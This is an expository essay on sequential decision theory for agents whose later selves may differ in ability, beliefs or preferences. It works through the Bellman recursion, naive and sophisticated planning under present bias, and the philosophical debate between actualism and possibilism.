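# Decision theory for agents whose future selves may have different abilities or preferences

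## What standard theory assumes about the later self

Decision theory studies how the choices of an agent, usually a person, ought to fit with the agent's beliefs and preferences. Sequential decision theory deals with choices made in series, where earlier choices determine which later ones are available. For example, a student chooses a degree and, years later, a career. Planning such a series requires assumptions about the "later self", the same agent at the time of the later choices. Standard theory assumes that the later self has the same preferences as the present one, remembers everything and makes no mistakes. But people's tastes change, and they forget things and get tired, though they also learn and often get better at choosing. Economists, philosophers and theorists of self-modifying machines have all asked how an agent should plan when it knows this about itself, and most of their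 answers start from the standard theory and drop part of it.

### Utility and expected utility

An agent's preferences rank options. Suppose the ranking is complete (the agent can compare any two options) and transitive (if the agent likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, it likes C at least as much as A). Then a list of numbers can represent the ranking, with the preferred option always getting the higher number. A function that assigns such numbers is a utility function. So far only the order of the numbers matters, so 1, 2, 300 would work as well as 1, 2, 3.

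Planning under uncertainty takes more than a ranking of outcomes, because the agent has to weigh a small chance of something very good against a large chance of something fairly good. Decision theorists usually measure how strongly an agent prefers one outcome to another by using lotteries. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), a person ranks three holidays with Cardiff first, Bangkok second and Amsterdam last, and is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam gets utility 0 and Cardiff 1, Bangkok must get 3/4, which is the lottery's expected utility (the utility of each prize times its probability, added up). The zero and unit of the scale are arbitrary, as with temperature, but fixing them determines the other numbers. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern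 showed in 1944 that an agent whose preferences among lotteries meet a few further conditions always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. Standard theory accepts these conditions, though philosophers dispute several of them.

### Trees, plans and policies

A decision tree sets out a series of choices in the order they come up. The agent picks the branch at a choice node, while chance determines it at a chance node, with probabilities the agent can estimate.

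A translator has two offers. Safe is a routine commission, worth 6 to her. Ambitious is a long and difficult novel, which leads to a second choice node halfway through, where her later self either continues with proper care (Careful, worth 10) or rushes the rest to be finished with it (Shortcut, worth 2). All three numbers come from her utility function at the first node, before she accepts either offer, and they have the same meaning as the numbers in the holiday example. Since 6 is halfway between 2 and 10, she is indifferent between the routine job and an even chance of a careful or a rushed translation of the novel.

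A plan lists what to choose at every choice node that the agent may reach while following it. The translator has three plans: Safe, Ambitious and then Careful, and Ambitious and then Shortcut. Researchers on learning agents work more often with policies. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2018) defines a policy as a function from histories to the next action, so a policy specifies an action even for histories that the agent's own choices rule out. The translator has four policies, because Safe comes in two versions that differ in what she would have done with the novel.

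Listing and comparing all of these soon becomes impractical. With three rounds, two actions in each round and two possible observations after each action, there are 128 plans and more than two million policies. Backward induction avoids the list by starting at the last choice nodes. It finds the best option at each, treats the node as an outcome with that option's value, and then moves one step back towards the start. The three-round tree takes 21 comparisons. The translator's tree takes two. At the second node, 10 exceeds 2, so the node gets the value 10, which exceeds 6 at the first node. Standard theory therefore values Ambitious at 10 and recommends it.

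### The recursion and what it takes for granted

The mathematician Richard Bellman gave this procedure its general form. Bellman (1954), in *The Theory of Dynamic Programming*, argued that nobody needs the complete sequence of decisions in advance, only a rule that picks the present decision from the present state of the system. His principle of optimality is that, whatever the first decision was, the remaining decisions of an optimal policy must be optimal for the state which that decision produced. For an agent that may receive some utility at each step, the principle leads to this equation:

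V(h) = max over a of [ u(h, a) + Σ P(o | h, a) · V(h, a, o) ]

Here h is the history so far, and a is an action available after it. The action's immediate utility is u(h, a), and P(o | h, a) is the probability that the agent observes o next. The sum runs over all possible observations. The value function V gives the expected utility from a given point on, and at the end of the tree it equals the utility of the final outcome. So the value now is the best that any action offers, counting its immediate utility and the expected value of the position it leads to. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent improves its policy using rewards, uses a version that shrinks later value by a constant factor at each step. Wu (2023) calls this version the field's workhorse.

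Adding immediate utility to later value is a separate assumption, and it can mislead when a choice affects the number of steps. The essay *Aggregating utility across time* compares a life of eleven stages worth 1 each with a life of one stage worth 10. The long life has the higher total, 11 to 10. Subtracting 2 from the value of every stage should change nothing, but it gives the short life the higher total, 8 to −11. Philosophers and economic theorists mostly avoid this problem by attaching utility to the whole course of events. The translator's tree does the same, with all its utilities at the ends and zero for each step before them.

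The assumption about the later self is in the V on the right-hand side, which contains another "max over a" with the same u and the same P. The equation therefore gives the right value only if whoever acts at the later node ranks outcomes by the present utility function, has degrees of belief equal to the present probabilities conditional on the observation o, and always picks the option that comes out best. The second condition is the rule of conditionalisation, under which an agent that becomes certain of something should have new degrees of belief equal to its old ones conditional on that thing. The third is perfect competence, where competence means how reliably an agent picks the option that is best by its own utility function.

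A small alteration brings all this into the open. As lecture notes in Tel Aviv University's *The Optimality Principal* point out, anyone who replaces the maximum with the action that some given policy takes gets an equation for the value of that policy:

W(h) = u(h, π(h)) + Σ P(o | h, π(h)) · W(h, π(h), o)

Here π(h) is the action that the policy π prescribes after h. The equation does not require π to be a good policy. If π describes what the later self will in fact do, for whatever reason, then W is the value the earlier self can expect by its own utility function and beliefs. W never exceeds V, and it is lower than V at any point from which π may still lead to a suboptimal action. Standard theory plans as if the later self will achieve V. If the translator's later self takes Careful with probability q, Ambitious is worth 10q + 2(1 − q). The standard figure of 10 assumes q = 1. At q = 0,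 Ambitious is worth only 2, and she would do much better with the routine job.

Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that an environment may modify the algorithm of an agent that is part of it, so the agent's actions might differ from the ones it planned. They set this aside because they are interested in problems that arise even when the agent's model is accurate in the ways that matter to it.

### Four ways in which a later self can differ

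A later self may have more or fewer actions available, and it may choose better or worse among them. It may also have lost or changed some of its beliefs, and its preferences may have changed. Only a change in the available actions leaves the recursion as it was.

Bellman's paper includes a case in which the later self may lose all ability to act. A miner owns two gold mines, Anaconda and Bonanza, and one machine, and must choose where to use the machine for as long as it runs. In Anaconda, the machine digs out a fixed fraction of the remaining gold with probability p and breaks beyond repair with probability 1 − p. Bonanza has its own fraction and probability. Once the machine breaks, the later self can mine nothing. The ordinary recursion handles this by recording how much gold each mine still holds and setting the value from the moment of breakage on to zero. The solution is to dig where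 the ratio of immediate expected gain to immediate expected loss is higher, though this rule does not carry over to more complicated problems. The miner thus plans for a later self who may be unable to mine, but who will do exactly what the miner would wish while the machine still runs.

The translator can treat her own abilities in this way. Suppose there is a 1/4 chance that the publisher will bring the deadline forward, ruling out Careful. A chance node after Ambitious then leads either to a choice node with both options, worth 10, or to one with Shortcut alone, worth 2, so Ambitious is worth 3/4 × 10 + 1/4 × 2 = 8. Gains in ability work the same way. If there is instead a 1/4 chance of finding a co-translator, with whom the novel would be worth 14, Ambitious is worth 11. In both cases, every later choice node still has the value of its best available option.

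Now suppose that both options are open and the later self takes Shortcut anyway. She may still care about the book and know all the relevant facts, but choose badly because she is tired. Or she may have forgotten that the publisher promised a second edition if the reviews were good, and so believe that care no longer pays. Or she may have come to value free evenings more than the book, so that by her new utility function Careful is worth 3 and Shortcut 7. In all three cases Ambitious is worth 2 by her original utility function, but the standard calculation gives 10. The error is in the rule the calculation assumes she uses to choose among the available actions. Correcting the list of actions would not help, since Careful was already on it.

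The planner can also write its later choice into the state of the world, treating "I shall take Shortcut" as a fact like the broken machine. *Aggregating utility across time* recommends something close to this, that the agent regard its later self as it would another agent and count later choices among the states of the world. This works formally, but it turns the second choice node into a chance node, where the planner assigns probabilities instead of taking a maximum. To assign them, the planner needs an account of how the later self chooses, which the standard recursion doesn't require. Where preferences or beliefs have changed, the planner must also keep two sets of numbers at that node, one to predict what the later self will pick and one to value the pick from the present point of view. The standard recursion uses a single set for both purposes.

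Growth in competence is easy to overlook in this scheme because, within a given tree, it can never raise the value above V. But it matters to an agent that knows it currently chooses badly. If that agent assumed it would keep making errors at its present rate, it would undervalue Ambitious.

### Dynamic consistency

An agent is dynamically consistent when the plan it judges best now is still the one it judges best when the later steps come due. The translator who set out to be careful and has come to prefer her evenings fails this condition. Many people fail it without any such change of heart. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* describes how people discount later rewards so that they prefer a larger, later reward to a smaller, earlier one while both are distant, but reverse that preference as the earlier one draws near. For example, someone may plan for years to save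 for retirement but spend the money each time an opportunity to save arrives.

An agent's horizon can have the same effect. Everitt and colleagues contrast an agent that cares about everything up to a fixed final date, which is consistent, with one that always looks a fixed number of steps ahead. Suppose an agent of the second kind counts only the current step and the next. At step 2 it can take a reward of 3 or wait for a reward of 5 at step 3. At step 1 the larger reward is beyond its horizon, so it plans to take the 3. At step 2 the larger reward is within its horizon, so it waits, even though it has learned nothing new.

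Changing one's mind because of new information differs from changing one's preferences. Suppose the 10 for Careful is an average. The careful translation is worth 12.5 if the publisher survives, which has probability 4/5, and nothing if it goes bankrupt, while Shortcut is worth 2 either way. If the news will arrive before the second choice, the best plan is to choose Careful if the publisher survives and Shortcut if not, which is worth 4/5 × 12.5 + 1/5 × 2 = 10.4. A translator who rushes the book after the bankruptcy is following her plan, and her utility function over outcomes hasn't changed. If she rushes it even though the publisher survived, she has departed from the plan. The test is whether the earlier self, given the same information, would have wanted the same choice. The news adds the extra 0.4 only if the later self will use it as the earlier self would. Both kinds of change can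 happen together, as when a first child teaches its parents many facts and also changes what they want.

Stable tastes do not guarantee consistency. In work from 1976 onwards, the economist Peter Hammond argued that only an agent with expected-utility preferences and conditionalised beliefs can plan to follow whichever path through a decision tree looks best at the start. The philosopher Brian Skyrms similarly argued that an agent that intends to revise its beliefs other than by conditionalising will, in certain contrived trees, choose a strategy that is sure to leave it worse off than another available strategy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on decision theory, critics reject different parts of Hammond's argument. Some deny that a rational agent must plan around its later preferences when it could hold to its original plan, and others think his notion of consistency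 is too crude. Economists are still working out when consistency holds in particular models. In *Time consistency and separation*, Kubler, Selden and Wei (2026) derive necessary and sufficient conditions for it for a consumer who decides over time how much to spend and how to invest the rest.

Dynamic consistency concerns what the later self judges best, not whether she is able to act on that judgment. A translator who still thinks Careful is the better option at the second node, but takes Shortcut because she is tired, is dynamically consistent even though her plan fails.

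## Predicting one's own later choices

If the translator knows that she will come to prefer free evenings to a careful translation, she can take this into account before she agrees to translate the novel. The best-known case of this foresight is Odysseus, who longed to hear the Sirens but feared that their song would lure him into danger. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account, he had his companions tie him to the mast and told them to resist his attempts to get free.

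Strotz's *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955) studies a person who makes the best plan for consuming a fixed stock over time and may reconsider it later. Strotz found that the person will generally depart from the plan, even if everything turns out as expected. A naive planner, whom Strotz called a spendthrift, fails to recognise this and keeps making plans and abandoning them. Someone who does recognise it can precommit by removing later options, as Odysseus did when he had himself tied to the mast, or by attaching a penalty to them. Strotz had his own salary spread over twelve months instead of nine, although this meant giving up interest he could have used. Where precommitment isn't feasible, a sophisticated planner can choose the best plan among those they will actually carry out, which Strotz called "consistent planning".

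Peter Hammond's 1976 example of the potential addict shows the difference between naive and sophisticated planning in a case without uncertainty. A man deciding whether to try a drug would most like to take it and stop before it harms him. His second choice is never to take it, and his last is to become an addict. He is certain that he will want to continue once he has taken it. A naive planner takes the drug, intending to stop, and becomes an addict. A sophisticated planner sees that he would not stop, so he refuses the drug because the only alternative is addiction. Odysseus would have been in the same position if he'd had no rope to bind him to the mast, and his best option would have been to stay out of earshot of the Sirens.

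### The two procedures

A naive planner works forwards. At each choice node, it ranks all the remaining plans by its current utility function and takes the first step of the best one. At the next node, it does the same with whatever utility function it has by then.

A sophisticated planner works backwards:

1. Go to the last choice nodes. At each, find the option that the self at that node will choose, using the utility function it will have there.
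2. Strike out the options it will not choose.
3. Move back one node. For each option there, trace what the later selves will do all the way to the final outcome. Compare these outcomes by the utility function of the self at this node, and strike out every option but the best.
4. Repeat until the present node.

This method carries back a prediction of the choice at each later node, whereas ordinary backward induction carries back a value. In the translator's tree, her later self prefers Shortcut, so she rules out Careful when planning. The novel is then worth only 2 to her present self, and she takes the routine job. If she had carried back her later self's value of 7, she would have accepted the novel by mistake.

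The procedure also supplies the policy π that the equation for W in the previous section took as given. If u_h is the utility function of the self that acts after history h, then

π(h) = the action a that maximises the expected value of u_h, given a now and π afterwards.

The naive translator compares 10 with 6, accepts the novel, and ends up with 2. The sophisticated translator ends up with 6. A resolute planner who accepted the novel and then stuck to Careful would get 10.

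### Why preferences reverse as time passes

The way people discount later costs and benefits, giving them less weight than present ones, is a more ordinary cause of changing preferences than drugs or Sirens. O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999), in *Doing It Now or Later*, give the example of someone who must do seven hours of unpleasant work on 1 April or eight hours on 15 April. They expect that virtually everyone asked in February would choose the seven hours, but that on 1 April most people would put the work off.

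The standard way to model impatience is exponential discounting, which gives utility that arrives s periods from now the weight δ^s, where δ is between 0 and 1. If δ is 0.9 and the periods are years, utility a year away has a weight of 0.9, and utility two years away has a weight of 0.81. This kind of discounting makes people impatient, but it can't make them change their minds just because time has passed.

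Let λ(s) be the weight a person gives to utility s periods away, with λ(0) = 1. At date 0, the weight on date t + 1 relative to date t is λ(t + 1)/λ(t). When date t arrives, this relative weight is λ(1). The trade-off stays the same only if the two are equal. If they are equal at every date, each further period of delay multiplies the weight by λ(1), so λ(s) = λ(1)^s, which is exponential discounting. Strotz proved the corresponding result in continuous time.

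The result applies to weights that depend on how far away in time something is, but a weight can also depend on the calendar date. In Strotz's example, a man may look forward to champagne on 26 September because it is his birthday. If that is the only reason he gives the date special weight, the weight will not change as the day approaches, and he will not revise his plans on that account.

Economists often model the April reversal with quasi-hyperbolic discounting, which Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak proposed in 1968. Successive periods, starting with the present, have weights of 1, βδ, βδ², βδ³ and so on. The factor β applies equally to everything that is not immediate, and a value below 1 represents a bias towards the present. Today, a person with this bias gives the day after tomorrow δ times the weight of tomorrow, but when tomorrow comes, they give the following day only βδ times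 the weight of the current one.

The online chapter *Sophisticated present bias* works through a case with β and δ both at 0.95. The agent can have $100 next week or $110 in two weeks, and may reconsider next week. Today the two options are worth 90.25 and 94.31, so the agent prefers to wait for the $110. A week later they are worth 100 and 99.28, so it takes the $100. The switch surprises a naive agent but not a sophisticated one, and both end up with $100. Predicting the switch doesn't help the sophisticated agent because it has no alternative like the routine job that the translator can take.

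### A report and a film

O'Donoghue and Rabin studied when people do a task that they must do exactly once. They set δ at 1 and β at 1/2, so that anything in the future counts half as much as it would now, and compared naive and sophisticated people with the same bias.

In their first example, someone must write a report for work on one of four Saturdays and will miss the film showing at the cinema that day. The films get better each week, with values of 3, 5, 8 and 13. The reward for the report comes later and is the same whenever the person writes it, so only the value of the missed film matters. Without present bias, the person would write the report on the first Saturday and lose 3. With present bias, the person compares the full value of today's film with half the value of the film on the later Saturday when they expect to write the report instead.

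| Saturday | Cost today | Naive: expected cost of waiting, halved | Sophisticated: expected cost of waiting, halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2.5 (expects to write on Saturday 2), waits | 2.5 (expects to write on Saturday 2), waits |
| 2 | 5 | 4 (expects to write on Saturday 3), waits | 6.5 (expects to write on Saturday 4), writes |
| 3 | 8 | 6.5 (expects to write on Saturday 4), waits | 6.5 (expects to write on Saturday 4), would wait |
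| 4 | 13 | must write | would have to write |

The naive person puts off the report three times and misses the best film, worth 13. The sophisticated person knows that they would delay on the third Saturday, so putting it off on the second would mean missing that film. They therefore write the report on the second Saturday and miss a film worth 5.

In the other example, the person has a coupon for one film and can't afford another. The films are the same, but their values are now immediate rewards. Someone without present bias waits for the last film and gets 13. The naive person waits on the first two Saturdays, because half of 13 is 6.5, which is more than 3 or 5. On the third Saturday, the naive person sees the film, because 8 is more than 6.5. The sophisticated person foresees this. On the second Saturday, waiting would lead to the film worth 8, which counts for only 4, so the second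 Saturday's self would take the 5. On the first Saturday, waiting would therefore lead to 5, which counts for only 2.5, so the sophisticated person sees the first film and gets 3.

The sophisticated person expects less from waiting than the naive person does. O'Donoghue and Rabin prove that, with a single activity, the sophisticated person therefore never acts later than the naive one. This counteracts the tendency to delay when costs are immediate, but strengthens the tendency to act too soon when rewards are immediate.

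"Doing It Now or Later" also shows that even a slight present bias can greatly reduce long-run utility, the value the person would assign in advance with every period weighted equally. If no cost or reward can exceed X, the loss can't exceed 2X. When costs are immediate, a naive person can lose nearly 2X however close β is to 1, because many delays can each add a little to the loss. A sophisticated person's greatest possible loss approaches zero as β approaches 1. When rewards are immediate, the results for the two people are reversed. The sophisticated person's last self will act slightly too early, so the one before acts slightly earlier still, and the small losses add up back to the first period.

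Sophistication can also lead someone to overcompensate. Suppose a student must write a paper on Friday, Saturday or Sunday. The immediate costs are 3, 8 and 13, and the later rewards are 12, 18 and 18. Without present bias, Saturday is best, with a net value of 10. But on Saturday, a student with a β of 1/2 will prefer to wait until Sunday. A sophisticated student foresees this and writes the paper on Friday, for a net value of 9, even though impatience would normally cause delay. A naive student writes it on Sunday, for a net value of 5.

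An odder example has three periods, with immediate rewards of 0, 5 and 1 and later costs of 1, 8 and 0. The sophisticated person acts in the first period, which has a cost and no reward, even though the third has a reward and no cost. If the person waited, their second-period self would take the reward of 5 and incur the cost of 8, and the person would rather lose 1 than let that happen.

The rule that sophisticated people act sooner fails when there is more than one thing to do. For example, suppose three weekly films are worth 6, 11 and 21, and β is again 1/2. With one coupon, the sophisticated person uses it in the first week. With two coupons, using one in the first week would lead the person to use the other in the second and miss the best film. Skipping the first film leaves only two films for two coupons, so the sophisticated person waits and sees the last two, while the naive person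 sees the first two.

### Planning in task graphs

These examples all concern when to act. *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias* (Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan, 2016) extended the analysis to tasks with any number of steps and routes. It represents a task as a graph, a network of nodes joined by one-way links, and the agent must get from the start to the goal. Each link has a cost, and no route returns to a node it has left. At each node, the agent multiplies the cost of the next link by a factor b greater than 1 and counts all later costs in full. A b of 2 has the same effect as a β of 1/2, since doubling the immediate cost gives it the same relative weight as halving all later costs.

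A sophisticated planner's total cost is at most b times the minimum. The proof works backward from the goal. At any node, the planner could take the best next step. The planner perceives the cost of that option as b times the cost of the step plus the cost the later selves will incur, which by the same argument is at most b times the minimum from there. The perceived total is therefore at most b times the minimum from the current node. The option the planner actually picks has a perceived cost no higher than this, and its true cost is no higher than its perceived cost.

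No such limit applies to naive planners. Suppose a job costs 1 today, its cost grows by a factor of 1.9 every day, and the deadline is ten days away. If b is 2, doing the job today always feels slightly worse than doing it tomorrow, so the naive planner leaves it until the last day, when it costs about 613. The sophisticated planner does it immediately at a cost of 1. If a reward starts at 1 and grows at the same rate, the naive planner waits until the second-to-last day and collects about 323, when waiting one more day would have brought 613. The sophisticated planner takes 1 on the first day. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that a naive planner always gets at least 1/b of the best possible total reward. A sophisticated planner may get a fraction that shrinks exponentially as the graph grows.

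These are worst cases, and in a particular graph a sophisticated planner can incur a higher total cost than a naive one, even when there are only costs. One construction in the paper, with b = 2 and convenient numbers put in, has two routes. Route A costs 100 now and then either 1 at the next step or 1.9 at the step after that. Route B costs nothing now and 201.8 later. The naive planner expects to finish Route A for 1, so Route A feels like 201 and the planner chooses it over Route B. It then delays and incurs a total cost of 101.9. The sophisticated planner predicts the delay, so Route A feels like 201.9 and it chooses Route B, at a total cost of 201.8.

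Kleinberg and colleagues also let the agent give up, and add a reward for reaching the goal. A naive planner may start the task and then abandon it, but a sophisticated one never does, since it knows at the start whether it will finish. However, a larger reward can deter the sophisticated planner from starting. Suppose the first stage of a task costs 3, after which the agent can either finish at once for 3 or wait at no immediate cost and finish later for 5. Again b is 2, so immediate costs feel doubled. If the reward is 9.5, the agent knows it would abandon a late finish, which would feel like 10 when it came due. It would therefore finish at once, and it starts because the whole task feels like 9 (6 now and 3 later). If the reward is 10.5, the agent would be willing to finish late, so after the first stage it would choose to wait. The whole task then feels like 11 at the start (6 now and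 5 later), which is more than the reward, so the agent doesn't start.

- If the reward is 9, a self that had put off the ending would give up. The middle self therefore finishes at once. From the start, the whole task feels like 6 + 3 = 9, and the agent begins.
- If the reward is 10, the late finish has become acceptable, and the middle self will prefer it, because 5 later feels better than 3 now. From the start, the task feels like 6 + 5 = 11, and the agent refuses.
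- If the reward is 11, the agent begins, and takes the more expensive way to finish.

So anyone who wants to motivate a sophisticated planner can't simply raise the reward until the planner agrees. Kleinberg and colleagues left open whether there is an efficient way to find the smallest reward that works.

### Ties, several solutions and partial awareness

The sophisticated procedure requires predicting what each later self will choose, and preferences alone don't always determine that choice. Suppose the translator's later self will value Careful and Shortcut equally. By the translator's present utility function, the novel could be worth 10 or 2, depending on which option the later self picks, and the procedure can't predict that. O'Donoghue and Rabin assume that a person who is indifferent between acting and waiting will act, which gives each type of planner exactly one strategy in their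 model. They note that exact ties are rare and that more general definitions could allow additional solutions when ties occur.

Without a last node, there can be several solutions even if nobody is ever indifferent. Suppose the translator owes her publisher a foreword and has no deadline. Writing it is a loss of 3 to her in the week she does it, and each week of delay adds 2 to a fine that she pays after she has finished. With a β of 1/2, she would rather write it next week (half of 3 + 2, or 2.5) than now, but she would rather write it now than in two weeks (half of 3 + 4, or 3.5). If she expects to write only in even weeks, it makes sense to write in even weeks and wait in odd ones. The same reasoning applies if she expects to write only in odd weeks. Either prediction is correct if she believes it, so her preferences alone don't determine whether she writes this week. A deadline would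 determine it, but the answer would depend on whether the number of weeks left was odd or even, however distant the deadline.

Economists often treat such problems as games between a person's selves at different times. Siniscalchi (2010), in *Dynamic Choice under Ambiguity*, showed that this interpretation isn't necessary by deriving consistent planning under uncertainty from assumptions about a single individual's preferences among decision trees. Selden and Wei (2015), in *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency*, considered a person with changing tastes who consumes a single good over time. They gave two sufficient conditions for the naive and sophisticated plans to be unique and identical, in which case the person never revises the plan.

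O'Donoghue and Rabin think that most people are partly naive and partly sophisticated. They note that smokers who have repeatedly failed to quit may still predict that they will have the willpower tomorrow. One way to model this is to give the planner both a true bias and a belief about the bias of its later selves. The planner then predicts their choices with the sophisticated procedure, but uses the wrong value for their bias.

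A more accurate belief about one's future β doesn't always lead to a better result. In the report example, the true β is 1/2. Someone who believes it will be 0.6 from next week on writes the report on the second Saturday, as a fully sophisticated person would. Someone who believes it will be 0.7 keeps expecting to write the report the following Saturday and ends up missing the best film, as an entirely naive person would. But someone who believes it will be 0.62 writes the report on the first Saturday, which is the best outcome. This person expects that, after waiting once, they would wait again on the second Saturday and write the report on the third, missing a film worth 8.

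Kleinberg and colleagues found that, in the worst case, a planner that even slightly underestimates its bias can do as badly as a naive one, with costs that grow exponentially with the size of the graph. If it overestimates its bias, believing the factor to be b′ instead of b, its total cost is never more than b′ times the minimum. Overestimating is therefore the safer error when costs are immediate. It offers no such protection when rewards are immediate, where even an accurate forecast can lead to very poor results.

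A planner might also be unsure of its bias, rather than confidently wrong about it. Kleinberg and colleagues left the general case open, but in the translator's tree she should accept the novel if she thinks her later self is more likely than not to choose Careful. Uncertainty might also stop sophisticated people from acting ever earlier in cases like the film example, since a little uncertainty about the other player can sustain cooperation in repeated games. O'Donoghue and Rabin suspect this idea has some merit, but they point out that each self acts only once, so today's self would have to learn about tomorrow's from the fact that yesterday's self waited. They are also cautious about assuming that naive people learn from experience, since people who know they underestimate how long projects take still underestimate their current one.

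All of this assumes that the planner can draw the decision tree. *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations* (2026), which takes Odysseus and the Sirens as its motivating example, considers trees that grow over time in ways that no one can model accurately in full detail. This limitation is more severe than the unforeseen contingencies that economists usually study, because they typically model those within a single set of possible states large enough to include any decision problem the agent may consider. A planner with such a tree can't start the sophisticated procedure from the last choice nodes, as it usually would, because it doesn't know what they are.

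## Whether to plan on what one will do or on what one could do

The sophisticated translator turns down the novel because she predicts that she would rush it. But she could accept it and translate it carefully, which would be the best outcome by her present utility function. Turning down good work because of a failing one could avoid may be realistic or just an excuse. Moral philosophers have argued over such cases since the 1970s, usually using the example of an academic called Professor Procrastinate.

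Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter discussed Procrastinate in *Oughts, Options, and Actualism* (1986), and Holly Smith had published an earlier version of the case in 1978. In the version given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019), someone asks Procrastinate to review a graduate student's paper before the student presents it at a job talk. If he agrees and writes the review, the student will get a first-rate job offer. If he declines, the student will get mediocre comments from someone else and a second-rate offer. If he agrees and writes nothing, the student will get no offer. These three outcomes rank in the same order as the translator's 10, 6 and 2. Procrastinate is able to write the review, but if he agreed to, he would freely choose not to write it.

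Actualists, including Jackson and Pargetter, think that an option's value depends on what would happen if the agent took it, including what the agent would do later. On this view, Procrastinate should decline. Possibilists think that an agent ought to do whatever belongs to the best series of acts the agent could perform from now on. On this view, Procrastinate should agree, because the best series is to agree and then write the review. The two sides can agree about what he is able to do but still disagree about whether his ability to write the review matters today, given that he won't use it.

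### Disasters and excuses

The main argument for actualism is that possibilism can recommend a foreseeable disaster. If Procrastinate agrees, as possibilists say he should, the student gets no job. Possibilists would give the same answer even if a missing review had far worse consequences, because their answer depends only on what Procrastinate could do.

The philosopher Christopher Woodard applies the same argument to a more ordinary plan. Smith is afraid of flying. Her best course is to buy a plane ticket and board the plane, but if she bought the ticket, she would stay at home. Woodard finds it hard to believe that this fact has no bearing on whether she should buy the ticket, and he sees no reason to treat moral choices differently. Michael Zimmerman, a possibilist, agrees that the two kinds of choice should be treated alike, but he says both depend on what the agent can control, and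 Smith can control whether she boards.

Possibilists also have to explain why a friend who knew Procrastinate well would advise him to decline. Fred Feldman answers that good advice is sometimes false. If a child always did the opposite of what we told him, and hundreds of lives depended on his turning right, we shouldn't tell him to turn right. This may explain the friend's advice, but it doesn't help someone planning alone, who can hardly follow advice they know to be false.

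A more useful reply distinguishes two kinds of obligation. Procrastinate has an unconditional obligation to agree and write the review. He also has a conditional obligation to decline, given that he won't write it. Possibilists who say this can give the translator the same practical advice as actualists, once she is certain that she would rush the novel. The two sides then disagree only about whether she has done anything wrong in turning it down.

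The main objection to actualism is that it lets people escape obligations by having bad characters. A conscientious professor would have to review the paper, while Procrastinate is excused because he is lazy. In a more extreme case, a murderer could kill nobody today or tomorrow. But if he killed nobody today, he would kill ten people tomorrow, and if he killed one person today, he would kill nobody tomorrow. Actualism implies that he ought to kill one person today.

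Jackson and Pargetter tried to answer this objection by saying that Procrastinate ought to decline and also ought to agree and then write. He can't do both, but in a passage quoted in *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009), they argue that he can still do everything he ought to do. He ought to decline only because he would not write the review if he agreed, so if he did agree and write it, he would have had no obligation to decline. Another passage in *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009) explains that which options to compare depends on the question. Declining is better than agreeing, but agreeing and then writing is the best complete course of action.

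This means giving up a plausible principle of logic, that anyone who ought to do A and B ought to do A. It also leaves the translator, who has to answer the publisher today, with one obligation that requires her to say yes and another that requires her to say no.

Possibilism can also excuse bad character. In an example by Travis Timmerman and Philip Swenson, Apathetic Andy can spend tonight reading the philosopher Peter Singer or playing video games. If he reads, he will give his spare money to charity tomorrow. If he plays, he will spend it on more games, though he could still give it away. Reading and then giving is no better than playing and then giving, so possibilism permits him to play. For the same reason, a possibilist may see no need to guard against a weakness that the agent could overcome.

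### What a present decision can secure

The translator might rush the novel because she accepts it already intending to rush, in which case sincerely deciding to be careful would change the outcome. Or she might rush it no matter what she decides today. Possibilists think she should accept in both cases, while under the simple form of actualism, she should decline in both. Securitists think she should accept in the first case and decline in the second. Cohen and Timmerman, in *Probabilism*, call a course of action securable if the agent can now form an intention that would lead to it.

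Smith arrived at a view like this by considering a driver behind a slow truck in a tunnel. The driver is about to change lanes, which is illegal and will disrupt traffic, and she isn't going to accelerate. Since she is changing lanes, it seems she should accelerate, to disrupt traffic less. Since she isn't accelerating, it seems she should stay in her lane. But if she followed both pieces of advice, she would drive into the truck. Smith concluded that advice about what to do now should never take for granted what the agent is freely doing now. The driver should choose the best combination of lane and speed that she can decide on, which is to stay in her lane at her present speed.

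Douglas Portmore's version of securitism adds a condition on the agent's attitudes. In *What Are Our Options?*, he argues that an agent's options at a time are the acts that are "scrupulously securable" at that time. Roughly, these are the acts that would follow if the agent had certain intentions and permissible beliefs and desires. Suppose that at 2 pm the only thing that would keep Doug from eating pizza at 6 pm is an irrational belief that his life depends on eating a healthy meal. Because he has no obligation to hold that belief, as of 2 pm he isn't obligated to eat the healthy meal.

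Critics object that this still excuses a vice if it is firmly enough established. Securitism's requirements can also change without new information. In a case adapted from Jacob Ross, Sally has an excellent character, but kidnappers are going to corrupt it. Whatever she intends now, she will kill at least one person in five years, and the best she can secure now is killing only one. Securitism therefore implies that she is now obligated to kill exactly one person then. When the day comes, however, she will be able to avoid killing anyone, and securitism will require that instead. Its defenders reply that she should treat future acts of her own that she can't now secure as she would treat another person's.

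Hedden (2012), in *Options and the subjective ought*, narrows the options further. He requires that the agent be able to take each option and believe that they can, and that what the options are depend only on the agent's beliefs and desires. On his view, an agent's options are the decisions they can make now. *What are our options? (again)* quotes his example of Jane, a hiker who comes to a fast creek. She is able to wade across, and doing so would be best, but she seriously doubts that she can. Hedden denies that she ought to wade across. She can decide to try, but the value of that decision must reflect how likely she thinks she is to fail.

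The same applies to the translator. She cannot both accept the novel and translate it carefully today, but she can decide today to do both. As before, accepting makes sense only if she is more likely than not to be careful, so she needs to know how much today's decision will influence her later self.

Hedden's view of options fits well with time-slice rationality, the broader position that what it is rational for an agent to do at a time depends only on her state of mind at that time. On this view, an agent's earlier and later selves have no special authority, so an old plan is relevant only if it is evidence of something or if she still cares about it. The translator's earlier decision to be careful would not by itself give her later self a reason to be careful.

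### Resolute planning and separability

Edward McClennen rejected this conclusion in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). In his view, the sophisticated translator gets 6 instead of the resolute translator's 10 because sophisticated agents cannot rely on their own decisions. *Rationality and Success* (Greene 2013) quotes McClennen as wanting rationality to be "a positive capacity, not a liability".

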